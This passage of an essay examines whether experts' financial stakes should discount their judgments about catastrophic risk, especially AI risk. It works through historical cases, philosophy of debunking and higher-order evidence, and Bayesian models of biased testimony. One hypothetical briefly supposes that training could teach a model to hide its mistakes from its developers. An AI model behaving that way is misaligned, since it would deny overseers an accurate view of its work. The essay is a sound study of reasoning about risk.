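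ExxonMobil rejects the accusation. A spokesman told Fortune (2023) that critics had recast "well intended, internal policy debates" as a disinformation campaign, and that the company's research had produced about 50 peer-reviewed publications. Exxon's scientists did publish their work, but that doesn't explain why the chief executives contradicted it. The critics have interests too. Supran and colleagues disclose that two of them gave expert advice in lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns to sell oil shares. This may well have influenced which public statements they quoted, but it is less likely to have affected the accuracy scores, because anyone can compare the old graphs with the temperature record.

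### Seeing too much danger

Interested parties can also overstate a risk. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, American politicians warned of a "missile gap", in which the Soviets would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, Air Force intelligence estimated in late 1957 that the Soviets would have 500 by 1960, while the CIA estimated 100. At the end of 1960, the Soviets had two in place.

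The Air Force stood to gain bombers and missiles from a large Soviet threat, and the Army competed with it for money. CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) records that the Air Force often dissented from the joint estimates on the high side and the Army on the low side, so each service's disagreements suited its budget. The Army came closer to the truth, but this doesn't show that it reasoned better, since it may have favored low estimates because they suited its interests.

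Budgets also explain less of the error than accounts of the missile gap usually imply. The Air Force's figure for 1960 was 250 times too high, but the figure from the CIA, which had no missiles to buy, was still 50 times too high. The joint estimates were also slow to improve. One issued in February 1960 projected 140 to 200 Soviet launchers for the middle of 1961. In September 1961 the analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25, which was still somewhat high.

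The CIA's explanation is that its analysts had very little evidence. They could watch Soviet test flights but couldn't search most of the country for launch sites, so they decided that failing to find missiles did not mean there were none. This explanation suits the CIA, but it is plausible. Sherman Kent, the official who oversaw the estimates, wrote in early 1961 that the evidence was so fragmentary that the estimators would have preferred to give no numbers. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was also boasting about how many missiles his factories produced.

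Accounts differ about when the Air Force's estimates diverged from those of the other agencies. According to the Arms Control Association, the Air Force and the CIA were far apart in 1957. But in *Interview with Howard Stoertz* (War and Peace in the Nuclear Age, 1986), a CIA analyst recalled that the disparities did not emerge right at the beginning, and an internal CIA history (1975) traces the controversy to estimates prepared in late 1959. If the later date is right, the Air Force had the same stake for two years before its estimates diverged. One possible reason is that analysts at first estimated what the Soviets could build, and only later what they probably would build. Estimating what they would build leaves more room for judgment, and so perhaps for bias.

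### Scientists who held back

In the 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Many hoped to build careers on it. Even so, in 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to postpone some of these experiments because they might create dangerous microbes. As far as anyone knows, their colleagues complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safety rules for experiments suspected of being more dangerous, and to keep forbidding the riskiest ones.

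The biologists thought that nobody knew how great the danger was, and that it would be reckless to find out by accident. Decades of such research have caused no known epidemic, and American officials began to relax the rules within a few years. If the biologists were wrong, they were too cautious, even though their most obvious professional interest was to continue the research.

The usual objection is that restraint also served the biologists' own interests. By writing their own rules, they made it less likely that politicians would write harsher ones. The organisers largely kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda, so the meeting dealt with the questions that scientists were best placed to control. Lawyers at the conference also warned that laboratories could be sued if someone fell ill, and laboratory workers would have been among the first victims of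 an accident.

All of this gives the biologists selfish reasons for caution, but they still made a sacrifice by stopping work in a fiercely competitive field without knowing how long the pause would last or whether their rivals would keep to it. Asilomar is good evidence that experts can act against their immediate interests when they take a danger seriously, but weaker evidence that they will do so when caution also goes against their long-term interests.

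### Beyond the famous cases

Cases in which experts with a stake were wrong are more likely to be remembered and studied. If NASA had retired the shuttle after 24 safe flights, hardly anyone would have asked what its managers thought of the O-rings. The missile gap is famous because it turned out not to exist, and historians have little reason to study an oil company whose public statements matched its research. To find out how often a stake leads to error, we would also need the cases in which experts with a stake were right and those in which experts without one were wrong. Nobody has collected a complete set of cases for judgments about catastrophic risk.

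In medicine, sponsored studies can be compared with independent ones because thousands of published trials name their sponsor. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined earlier comparisons of drug and device studies funded by manufacturers with studies funded by others. The manufacturers' studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 independent studies reported that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The evidence on side effects was too thin to show whether the two groups differed.

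Sloppy methods don't seem to explain the gap, because the sponsored studies were about as sound as the others on the usual checks and were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. Companies may have compared their product with a weak rival or a poor dose, or left disappointing trials unpublished. They may also have paid mainly for trials of products that were likely to work, which would produce a gap without any bias. That can't be the whole explanation, because sponsored studies were also less likely than others to draw conclusions that agreed with their own results.

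An increase of about a quarter or a third is much smaller than NASA's thousandfold disagreement. The two figures measure different things, so they aren't directly comparable, but the medical figure is probably a better guide to the effect of a financial stake in an ordinary case. Medicine also has registered trials, regulators and patients whose outcomes eventually show whether a treatment works. Errors could be larger in fields without such checks.

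### Where the distortion got in

Several features recur in the cases that went wrong, though anyone who looks for common features in a handful of disasters will find some. The most important is probably slow feedback. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th, and officials had treated the earlier successes as evidence of safety. But the probability of 24 safe flights in a row was 79 percent if the true chance of disaster was 1 in 100, and almost 100 percent if it was 1 in 100,000. The safe flights therefore favoured the managers' figure by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3, which is very little support for a claim that the shuttle was a thousand times safer. Securitisation staff drew similarly weak reassurance from years of rising house prices. In the missile dispute, definitive proof came only with a satellite mission in late 1961, according to Day's *Of myths and missiles*.

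Exxon's scientists had to wait even longer to learn whether they were right, and they still made good projections. This may be partly because their question was precise. A forecast of warming in degrees per decade is harder to reinterpret than a judgment that something is "safe to fly". Outside scientists were also working on the same problem with similar models. NASA's officials, by contrast, could change what counted as a failed turbine blade, and the early missile estimates didn't clearly separate what the Soviets could do from what they would do. Where the standard was vague, people could adjust it gradually without feeling that they had abandoned it.

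Rival estimates existed in the two best-documented disputes, although the lack of one is often blamed for such misjudgments too. The Army put its dissents in writing, and in the spring of 1960 a working group under an Army officer concluded that the Soviets had only one operational launch site. The joint estimates still stayed far too high for another year, because no one had evidence that could settle the argument. At NASA, engineers' and managers' estimates differed by a factor of a thousand, but the managers could overrule anyone who dissented.

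The shuttle's flight software had such a dissenter, a separate group that tested each new version as a suspicious customer would. Feynman found that standards there had not gradually slipped as they had for the boosters and engines, though the programmers worked for the same agency under the same pressure to launch. It is an imperfect comparison because software is easier to test than a rocket. Managers had also recently proposed cutting back the tests because the tests so rarely found anything wrong.

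Judgments about AI catastrophe have the same slow feedback and much of the same vagueness. Suppose one person puts the chance of catastrophe in the next decade at 10 percent, as a cautious reading of Hubinger's estimate would, and another puts it at 0.1 percent. If each spreads the risk evenly over the ten years, both think the chance of getting through next year safely is about 99 percent or higher. A year without catastrophe should therefore hardly change either estimate.

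## Can the origin of a belief count against an argument?

A stake in the answer has sometimes led experts badly astray, but pointing out the stake does not refute their arguments. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. Suppose an engineer at a frontier lab argues that training can reward a model for hiding its mistakes, that her colleagues would struggle to notice, and that a very capable model with this habit would be dangerous. Even if she is saying this only to raise the price of her shares, her motive does not affect whether her premises are true or whether her conclusion follows from them.

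In the 1940s the writer C. S. Lewis named a version of this mistake "Bulverism", after an imaginary boy called Ezekiel Bulver. Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply that he only says so because he is a man. The boy concludes that nobody needs to refute an opponent, only to assume that he is wrong and explain how he came to be so silly. Lewis objected that one has to show that a man is wrong before explaining why he went wrong. Anyone can check the father's claim by measuring a triangle, whatever his motive for making it.

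Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI catastrophe for many years, made a related claim about experts in his 2007 essay *Argument Screens Off Authority*. An expert's opinion is evidence because experts tend to believe things for which there are good arguments. Once a reader has fully assessed the whole argument, the expert's endorsement provides no further evidence. By the same reasoning, an arguer's greed should not then lower the reader's confidence in the conclusion.

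A reader can hardly ever judge an argument without relying on the person making it, as Yudkowsky partly conceded. He noted that a good authority is more likely than a poor one to know of any evidence on the other side, and that hearing the arguments each one considered doesn't remove this difference. The case for or against AI catastrophe also rests on technical judgments, forecasts and test results that most people have to take on trust.

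### When every premise is true

A reader who can check every premise may still be misled if an interested advocate chose which premises she sees. Suppose a dangerous model has a 50% chance of failing each of a set of independent safety tests, and a safe model has a 20% chance. A new model takes 20 of these tests and fails four. A campaigner describes the four failures accurately and in detail but doesn't mention the 16 tests the model passed.

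Each failure is 2.5 times as probable if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. A reader who treats the four failures as a fair sample will raise 2.5 to the fourth power and get a likelihood ratio of about 39. If she started at even odds, she will be more than 97 percent sure that the model is dangerous. But each of the 16 passes is only 0.625 times as probable if the model is dangerous. The full record is about 47 times as probable if the model is safe, so she should be about 98 percent sure that it is safe.

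Companies can do the same thing in reverse. If another model fails 10 of the 20 tests and its maker publishes only the 10 passes, a trusting reader will think the evidence favours safety by about 110 to 1, when the full record favours danger by about 87 to 1.

The campaigner's motive helps explain why the reader heard about those four failures, though it doesn't affect whether they happened. Suppose she knows that there were 20 tests and that he would have presented four failures whenever he could find them. A dangerous model would almost certainly have failed at least four tests, and a safe one would have done so 59 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.7, which should make her about 63 percent sure that the model is dangerous. She doesn't need to call him a liar or ignore what he says. Asking for the other results would help her more.

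The campaigner may have misled himself first. If he remembers failures more easily than passes, as Kunda's account of motivated reasoning would predict, he could offer his four examples in good faith.

### Doubting one's own beliefs

Philosophers disagree about whether motives are relevant when someone examines her own belief, given that she already has her arguments in front of her. Their usual example is G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation from Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, while those from Harvard tended to reject it. (The distinction separates sentences that are true purely because of their meaning, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", from those whose truth depends on the world.) Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen apparently believed in the distinction because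 he had gone to Oxford, which is no reason to think it sound.

Roger White, in *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010), doubts that a discovery like Cohen's adds a separate reason to lose confidence. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, and Worsnip both reconstruct his case to answer it. White observes that all our beliefs have causes unrelated to their truth, so having such a cause is not a problem in itself. He would not know that David Hume was born in 1711 if he had never studied philosophy, but that doesn't make the date doubtful. He thinks Cohen should worry because equally clever people disagree with him, and that their disagreement would be just as worrying if it had nothing to do with universities. In his view, a dispute in which opinions follow people's backgrounds or interests gives nobody more reason to lose confidence than one in which opinions are scattered at random.

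Worsnip thinks the origin of a belief often matters. Random disagreement suggests at most that one side has reasoned badly. When opinions line up with interests, motives are more likely to be distorting the reasoning on both sides, so each side has a reason to suspect itself. This also explains why White need not doubt his belief about the date of Hume's birth. He holds it because he studied philosophy, and nothing about that cause suggests that he reasoned badly.

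Vavova also replies that the worry can survive when nobody disagrees. If a dictator had brainwashed an entire population, the absence of dissenters would not reassure anyone who found out. Likewise, if every AI researcher owned shares in the industry and thought its products safe, their agreement would be weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. White could answer that other people would have disagreed if they had escaped the influence. Vavova accepts that such possible disagreement may accompany every irrelevant influence, but she thinks the worry is that the belief may not have been reliably formed.

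Her own account starts from an imaginary experiment. A subject watches a video, reads some data on pet therapy for chronically ill elderly patients, and concludes that it works. The experimenters then write to say that half the subjects saw a video with hidden cues that biased them towards this reading of the data, but they won't say which half. The subject can't reasonably reply that pet therapy works and she believes it does, so she was lucky enough to see the video without the cues. She also can't dismiss the letter on the grounds that it isn't about pet therapy. The experimenters might conceivably have been biased by hidden cues too, but they have no evidence of it and needn't worry.

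Vavova concludes from this that, to the extent that someone has good independent reason to think she is mistaken about something, she must revise her confidence accordingly, as far as she can. "Mistaken" includes being unreliable or overconfident as well as being wrong. "Independent" means that the reason can't rely on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it. A lab employee who wonders whether her shares have affected her view that careful companies should race ahead can't use that view to dismiss the worry.

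White objects that independence requirements lead to scepticism about everything. No one can prove that their whole way of thinking is reliable without relying on it, so anyone who needed such a proof to keep a belief would have to give up all their beliefs. Vavova agrees that requiring this proof would be ruinous, but under her principle people have to revise their beliefs only when they have positive reason to think they are mistaken, and the bare possibility of error isn't such a reason.

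On her account, Cohen should probably worry. He thought the two universities trained philosophers equally well, so when he learned that they produced opposite opinions, he had no independent reason to think that Harvard was the one in error. He would not need to worry if he knew, for example, that W. V. Quine at Harvard was a captivating teacher and A. J. Ayer at Oxford was a dull one, because Harvard students would then be more likely to have been swayed by their teacher's charisma.

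Vavova admits that her principle doesn't tell people which way to revise their beliefs. This is a serious limitation in the case of AI risk. Public alarm could raise or lower the value of a lab employee's shares, so she may have good reason to think her estimate of the danger is unreliable without having any idea whether it is too high or too low.

### Should a convenient belief lower confidence?

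Worsnip goes further. He argues that the convenience of a belief is usually enough to justify some loss of confidence, even if the person has no other sign of bias. His argument has three premises:

1. If a belief is suspiciously convenient, that is at least some evidence that motivated reasoning produced it.
2. Evidence that motivated reasoning produced a belief is at least some evidence that the belief is irrational.
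3. Someone who gets evidence that her belief is irrational should become less confident in it.

So she should become less confident in a belief when she notices that it is suspiciously convenient. Selection can weaken the first premise, as it may among lab staff, but most of the philosophical dispute is about the third. That premise concerns higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well someone has reasoned rather than about the question itself.

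The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* illustrates the problem with a pilot, Aisha, who reads her gauges and correctly calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is at an altitude where thin air impairs people's reasoning without their feeling it, and pilots get such calculations right only half the time. Flying on would seem reckless, even though the altitude has nothing to do with how much fuel is in the tank and the gauges support her conclusion as strongly as before.

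Some philosophers therefore think she should remain confident about the fuel. Eyal Tal argues for a position of this kind, and Worsnip sets out the argument. If a person's belief is rational given the ordinary evidence, evidence that it is irrational is misleading. If the belief is irrational, she should already have given it up, so the new evidence is superfluous. She can see that the new evidence must be one or the other, and she should ignore evidence that she knows to be either misleading or superfluous.

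Worsnip replies that "superfluous" is ambiguous. If it means that the evidence doesn't change what Aisha ought to believe, she still shouldn't ignore the evidence, because it may alert her to a mistake she has missed. If it means that the evidence is of no use, then the evidence is superfluous only for someone who never makes mistakes. This reply seems right, because Aisha can't rely on her sums being correct when she has reason to doubt exactly that.

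Aisha could compromise by staying confident about the fuel while believing that her confidence is probably irrational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Sophie Horowitz pointed out an odd consequence of this. If Aisha did the same on many flights, she could count each of her confident conclusions as a success and infer from this record that the altitude never affected her.

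Another of Worsnip's arguments is more open to challenge. He argues that people who follow the rule "keep a convenient belief only if the evidence supports it" will keep nearly all their convenient beliefs, because motivated reasoning works by persuading them that the evidence is good. An opponent can say that this is a reason not to teach the rule, but doesn't show that the rule is false. Worsnip's answer relies partly on the controversial view that a rule about belief is true partly because it serves the purposes we should want such rules to serve, including criticism of self-interested arguments. Someone who rejects that view can still accept what he says about people who can't tell whether they have reasoned well.

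Even if he is right, the loss of confidence may be small. Suppose an employee would be 80 percent sure of a claim if her reasoning were sound and 50 percent sure if it were worthless. Suppose also that noticing how well the belief suits her raises her estimate of the chance that her reasoning was worthless from 10 percent to 30 percent. Her confidence should then fall from 77 percent to 71 percent. Aisha's confidence falls much further, to about 50 percent, because she knows how often pilots at her altitude make mistakes. Nobody has comparable figures for people who own AI shares.

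Aisha's case also helps reconcile this argument with Yudkowsky's. As the philosopher David Christensen points out, someone who reads the same dials while safely on the ground has no reason to doubt the calculation. Similarly, an engineer's shares give her a reason to doubt her own assessment, and they matter to anyone who relies on her judgment, but not to an outsider with no stake who has worked through the complete evidence himself.

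In many cases the right response may be to recheck the belief before deciding whether to revise it. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, imagines Silvia, an apolitical historian whose father is a prominent communist. She finds documents suggesting that the Soviet Union contained an outbreak of plague in the 1930s, and a friend who hasn't read them tells her that her upbringing makes her judgment untrustworthy. Yarandi thinks the remark is worrying but may not be enough to make her drop the belief, though it does give her a good reason to reread the documents or look for more. Worsnip would object that the same bias can affect the second reading. Silvia would do better to look for evidence she hasn't seen, or to ask someone with a different upbringing to read the documents.

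### The same charge in both directions

People who fear AI and people who dismiss its risks mostly direct these suspicions at each other, with each side saying the other holds its view because it is paid to. Lewis noticed the same symmetry in the politics of his day. People thought capitalists must be bad economists because everyone knew why they wanted capitalism, and they said the same of communists.

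Egeland (2022), in *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation*, shows that a debunking argument needs a causal premise about what a belief rests on and an epistemic premise that explains why a belief resting on it is unjustified. Pointing to an irrelevant cause doesn't establish the epistemic premise. Someone raised by flat-earthers would have believed that the earth is flat, but this doesn't cast doubt on anyone's belief that it is round. In the AI dispute, people who make either charge usually support the causal premise by pointing out that the money exists, and they take the epistemic premise for granted. But someone paid to work on AI safety will normally have arguments for her fear, so the critic has to show that the salary distorted how she chose or weighed them.

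The charges are also suspiciously easy to fit to opposite behaviors. A lab employee who warns of extinction can be accused of advertising a powerful product, and one who reassures the public can be accused of protecting the product from regulators. An employee who resigns can be accused of wanting fame if she gives interviews and of wanting to keep her equity if she leaves quietly. Any of these explanations might be true of somebody, but a critic who always has one ready learns nothing about motives from what people say.

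A likelihood ratio makes this precise. Suppose a critic thinks there is a 50 percent chance that money determines what Ines, the hypothetical lab researcher with shares in her employer, says in public. He thinks money is equally likely to push her towards alarm or reassurance, and that people with no financial motive are evenly split between the two. She is then 50 percent likely to sound the alarm whether or not money determines what she says. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and if she does sound the alarm, his estimate that money is responsible should stay at 50 percent.

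Now suppose he had committed in advance to the view that money makes lab staff reassuring nine times out of ten. Her alarm would then have a probability of 10 percent if money is responsible and 50 percent if it isn't. Because his prediction could turn out wrong, her alarm would be evidence about his suspicion. The likelihood ratio is one-fifth, so he should lower that suspicion from 50 percent to about 17 percent.

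A fair test of any such charge is whether the critic would have offered the same motive to explain the opposite opinion. If he would, he needs separate evidence that the motive influenced the opinion. Failing the test doesn't show that the motive had no effect. Money may push a fundraiser towards alarm and a lobbyist towards calm, but the critic has to say which of them Ines resembles before he hears her opinion. He could also check when her opinion changed or whether her private decisions match it, as researchers did with the mortgage bankers' homes.

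### Does debunking undermine the debunker?

Anyone who says that money has shaped another person's beliefs about AI risk can expect to be accused of the same thing. Columnists earn money by exposing hype, and safety advocates raise money by warning about complacency. This retort is no better than the original charge. If a columnist shows that a researcher's forecasts rose sharply after a lab hired her, his fee doesn't change the dates of the forecasts, but it is a reason to ask which researchers he left out.

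Worsnip suspects that some fellow philosophers deny the importance of motives because doing so protects their own suspicious views, though he admits that saying this is a little controversial. They could answer that his position is just as convenient for people who want to dismiss an argument without refuting it. Even if both suspicions were correct, the arguments would still need to be assessed.

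The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a deeper version of the problem. Sam believes that evidence of bad reasoning should lower a person's confidence, and then he gets evidence that he reasoned badly about that principle. If he follows it, he should doubt it. But if he stops believing it, he loses his reason for doubting it, so he should take it up again, and so on. The philosopher Adam Elga would not apply the principle to itself. Christensen thinks Sam can doubt the principle while still being bound by it, which avoids the loop but leaves him following a rule he isn't sure is rational. Egeland thinks debunking arguments can work, but says Amia Srinivasan has argued that they always defeat themselves.

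In the AI dispute, whether a debunking argument undermines itself depends largely on how many beliefs it targets. The claim that everyone believes what pays also applies to the person making it, and if it were a good reason to reject every belief, nobody would have any beliefs left with which to judge it. Vavova makes a similar point about total doubt, which is that people can evaluate evidence only against things they already take for granted. A claim that one group's estimates changed after its members received shares avoids this problem, because a critic can support it with dates and documents that don't depend on his own opinion about AI.

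### What a fair critique needs

Suppose an AI company starts paying Tomas, an economist, for advice, and he then begins to call AI catastrophe a fantasy. A critic who wants to use the fees against him should first work out which of his claims depend on his judgment. If he has published a calculation that readers can check in full, they should check it. The fees are relevant to claims that readers have to take on trust, and to what he may have chosen to leave out.

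She then needs evidence that the fees affected Tomas's view, and in a direction she would have predicted. It would help if he had put the risk at 10 percent before the company hired him and 0.1 percent afterwards, while similar economists without fees didn't move. Even then, he may have changed his mind because the company showed him better evidence. To show that the influence made him less reliable, the critic might look for signs that he stopped answering objections he used to take seriously, or that he accepts weak studies when they are reassuring.

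Her evidence must also be independent of the question in dispute. She can't argue that the danger is so obvious that only money could explain why Tomas misses it, because he could equally argue that it is so obviously imaginary that only grants could explain why she sees it. She should also be willing to draw the same conclusion about a researcher who raised her estimate from 0.1 percent to 10 percent after a safety foundation funded her. A critic who collects such cases from only one side is doing what the campaigner did with the four failed tests.

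Egeland notes that a sound debunking argument undermines the justification for a belief without showing the belief to be false, so even a successful critique won't show that Tomas is wrong. However much a reader discounts his reassurance, she shouldn't treat it as evidence of danger unless she has reason to think he is more likely to be reassuring when the danger is real. If she thought AI was safe only because Tomas said so, she should go back to whatever she thought before she heard of him.

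## How much should an expert's conflict of interest discount what they say?

A reader who can't check an expert's reasoning has to decide how far to trust the expert. In *Disagreement and Public Controversy*, Christensen (2014) imagines listening to high-school musicians at a contest and becoming convinced that Kirsten played significantly better than Aksel. The man in the next seat thinks the opposite, but then Christensen learns that the man is Aksel's father. Christensen hardly needs to revise his opinion, because he knows that parents tend to overrate their children.

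Christensen contrasts this with two friends who often eat out together, split the bill evenly and work out their shares mentally. When they checked their past disagreements with a calculator, each had been right equally often. Tonight one gets $43 and the other gets $45. The friend who got $43 can't reasonably use her own answer as evidence that the other made a mistake, because that answer is what they disagree about. Christensen's belief about parents doesn't depend on how well anyone played, so he can use it to discount what Aksel's father says.

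### When it is fair to call someone biased

Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, examines four ways in which people justify calling an opponent biased. In one, a person reasons that they are right, so their opponent is wrong, and that because the opponent is clever, well informed and hasn't made a careless slip, she must be biased. Ballantyne objects that this reasoning works equally well against anyone who disagrees, including people who know far more about the subject. Someone who relied on it would never have to change their mind.

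A more careful version applies when the evidence leaves an informed person only one reasonable view. Ballantyne borrows an example from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, who points out that some clever members of the Flat Earth Society know about the photographs from space. It seems fair to conclude that something has gone wrong with their thinking. But few disputes that people care about have evidence that decisive, and the dispute about AI catastrophe doesn't.

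Some people are confident that they aren't biased, so they conclude that if bias explains a disagreement, the other side must be biased. The philosopher Richard Fumerton argues roughly this way about some of his colleagues, while admitting that he may sound "like a bit of a jerk".

Ballantyne's remaining approach, which he thinks can succeed in easy cases, is to identify something that is known to distort judgment. It has three conditions:

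1. A certain factor tends to bias judgments about the question.
2. That factor applies to this person's judgment.
3. The critic knows of nothing that would counteract it.

Aksel's father meets all three conditions. But if he judged school music contests for a living and had special training in avoiding favouritism towards his own students, being Aksel's father would no longer be enough to show that he is biased. Ballantyne also notices that the third condition is too easy to meet, because a critic who never looks for a counteracting factor won't know of one. He suggests adding a requirement that the critic has searched properly for one.

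A critic could discount what Ines, the hypothetical lab researcher, says about AI risk because of her shares. The experiments with assigned roles give some reason to think that a stake like hers biases judgment. The critic should then look for evidence that she is less biased than her stake suggests, such as a record of forecasts that embarrassed her employer. He also needs to check whether he has a similar stake, because the same argument would then apply to his own opinion.

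Reasons to discount an expert can be suspiciously easy to find, even when they don't depend on who is right about the disputed question. Christensen imagines that economists are evenly divided over whether raising the minimum wage helps poor Americans. A liberal might discount the conservative economists because economists tend to be well off, and well-off people benefit when employers are free to pay what they like. A conservative might discount the liberal economists because universities tend to hire people who share the faculty's liberal views. Neither argument depends on the effects of the minimum wage, and both could be partly right. But Christensen warns that people will probably overestimate the strength of such arguments, because discrediting an opponent is an indirect way of supporting what they already believe.

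### Bias is easier to see in other people

*The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002) reports that students thought they were less biased than other people. In one survey, 24 Stanford students rated how prone they and the average American were to eight biases, such as letting self-interest affect their judgment of the greater good. On a scale from 1 to 9, they gave themselves an average of 5.31 and the average American 6.75. Another class also rated themselves as less biased than their own classmates (5.05 against 5.85), so the gap probably doesn't just reflect a low opinion of the average American.

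In another study, 91 students compared themselves with other Stanford students on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 of them rated themselves better than average overall. The researchers then told them that most people do this, and asked how an objective measure would rate them. Only 24 percent of the 79 accepted that they had rated themselves too highly. Another 63 percent stood by their ratings, and 13 percent thought they had been too modest. Some students in these last two groups were presumably right, but it is very unlikely that all of them were.

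Pronin and colleagues gave pairs of students a bogus test of social intelligence and randomly told one student in each pair that she had done well and the other that she had done badly. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the student with the high score thought the test was more valid. Students in those pairs thought their partner's score had influenced the partner's opinion of the test (4.30 on a seven-point scale) more than their own score had influenced theirs (3.57). The samples were small, but later replications with nearly a thousand people in total also found that people think they are less biased than others.

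Experience doesn't seem to make scientists better at recognizing their own bias. *Biases in ecological research* found that scientists thought bias was much less likely in their own studies than in other people's, and that the difference was twice as large among senior scientists as among those early in their careers.

Ballantyne attributes the blind spot partly to people judging others by their behavior but themselves by introspection. Introspection usually doesn't reveal bias, but people do remember trying hard to be fair. Fumerton's confidence in his own neutrality is therefore weak evidence that he is neutral, because he would probably feel the same way if he were biased. People also sometimes overestimate how biased others are.

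### Putting numbers on the discount

A critic with fair grounds for suspecting bias still has to decide how much difference it makes. Suppose an expert with no stake in the answer studies a risk and says either "serious" or "not serious". If the risk is serious, she says "serious" with probability 0.8. If it isn't, she says "serious" with probability 0.2. Her warning is four times as probable if the risk is serious as if it isn't, so it has a likelihood ratio of 4. A reader who thought there was a 10 percent chance that the risk was serious, or odds of 1:9, should move to odds of 4:9, or about 31 percent.

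Suppose another expert is equally accurate, but half the time a motive makes him say "serious" whatever he has found. If the risk is serious, he says so with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. If it isn't, he still says so with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.5, so his warning should still raise the reader's estimate, but only from 10 percent to 14 percent. The motive weakens his warning so much because it triples his false alarms while adding few correct warnings.

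*A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensic science, handles evidence that a court hears from a witness in a similar way. It uses a "lie factor", the probability that a witness reports evidence that doesn't exist, divided by the probability that he reports evidence that does. The biased expert's lie factor is 0.5, because he always passes on a genuine alarm and, when he has none, makes one up half the time.

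An expert's impressive scientific record makes little difference if the reader thinks that, half the time, a motive makes him call the risk serious whatever he believes. Even if he could never be mistaken about the risk, he would say "serious" with probability 1 if it was serious and 0.5 if it wasn't. Hearing him say it should therefore double the reader's odds, which would raise an estimate of 10 percent to about 18 percent.

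The result depends heavily on how often the reader thinks a motive dictates the expert's answer, and the blind spot can do the most harm when she estimates this. If she thinks it happens 10 percent of the time, the warning should move her to about 25 percent. If she thinks it happens 90 percent of the time, the warning should move her only to about 11 percent. A reader who uses the low figure for experts she likes and the high one for experts she dislikes can update very differently on the same warning, even if her arithmetic is correct.

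### Warnings that cost the speaker something

A warning that goes against an expert's own interest can deserve exactly as much weight as the same warning from an independent expert, although people often find statements against interest especially convincing. Suppose an independent expert warns with probability 0.8 if a risk is serious and 0.2 if it isn't. Another expert works for a company that sells the risky product, and half the time this makes her say "not serious" whatever she has found. She warns half as often, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1, but the likelihood ratio is 4 for both experts' warnings, so hers needs no discount for her conflict of interest.

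If a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a risk is serious, an independent expert who says "not serious" should reduce that estimate to about 3 percent. A company expert who says the same thing should reduce it only to about 7 percent, because she would often have said it even if the risk were serious.

A motive can also change how much evidence someone needs before speaking. The subjects in Ditto and Lopez's enzyme test could still accept bad news, but they took longer to do so. To model this, suppose that each expert forms an overall impression of how dangerous something looks and warns if that impression is strong enough. These impressions are normally distributed, with the same spread whether or not the risk is serious but a higher average if it is. For an unbiased expert to warn with probability 0.8 when the risk is serious and 0.2 when it isn't, the two averages must be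 about 1.68 standard deviations apart.

Now suppose the expert's job makes her need a stronger impression of danger before she speaks, so that she warns only half the time when the risk is serious. She will then warn only 4.6 percent of the time when it isn't. The likelihood ratio is nearly 11, so her warning should raise the reader's probability of serious risk from 10 percent to about 55 percent. Raising her threshold reduces false alarms by a much larger proportion than correct warnings, whereas a motive that determines her answer regardless of her impression reduces both by the same proportion.

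The table shows how probable a reader should consider a claim after hearing from one expert, if the reader starts at 10 percent. In the cases that include a motive, the motive dictates the expert's answer half the time.

| The expert's motive | After "serious" | After "not serious" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 3% |
| Dictates "serious" | 14% | 3% |
| Dictates "not serious" | 31% | 7% |
| Dictates either answer, equally often | 17% | 6% |
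| Raises the evidence needed for a warning | 55% | 6% |

The difference between 31 and 55 percent comes from different assumptions about how the motive works. A spokesman who repeats whatever his employer wants is close to the model in which the motive alone determines the answer. A researcher who examines unwelcome evidence more strictly but can still be persuaded by it is closer to the threshold model, and Kunda's account of motivated reasoning suggests that many people reason this way. If so, a warning that goes against the speaker's interests can be better evidence than one from an independent expert. But the warning must really go against those interests, and even an expert who resigns may be giving up less than it seems.

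The reader also needs to know which way the motive pushes. *Higher-Order Defeat Is Object-Independent* (DiPaolo 2016) describes Ron, a Republican, and Don, a Democrat, who each think their own party will probably win the next presidential election. Neither knows that he is a protective pessimist, someone who is less confident in the political outcomes he wants than the evidence supports. If they find out, DiPaolo thinks, each should become more confident that his own party will win. So learning that a belief is biased can be a reason to hold it more firmly. When the direction of the bias is unknown, as it may be for an employee whose company could profit from either alarm or calm, both her warnings and her reassurances deserve somewhat less weight.

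### When many experts agree

Listening to more experts may reduce these problems if their motives are separate. Siméon Denis Poisson gave a formula for combining witnesses in *Recherches sur la probabilité des jugements* (translated into English in Poisson, 2019). In modern terms, each independent witness multiplies the odds by their own likelihood ratio. Suppose ten experts all say the risk is serious, and each has a separate motive that dictates this answer half the time. Each expert's likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the combined ratio is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. This should raise the reader's probability that the risk is serious from 10 percent to about 87 percent. Each warning is weak evidence, but together they are much stronger because ten separate motives would rarely all operate at once.

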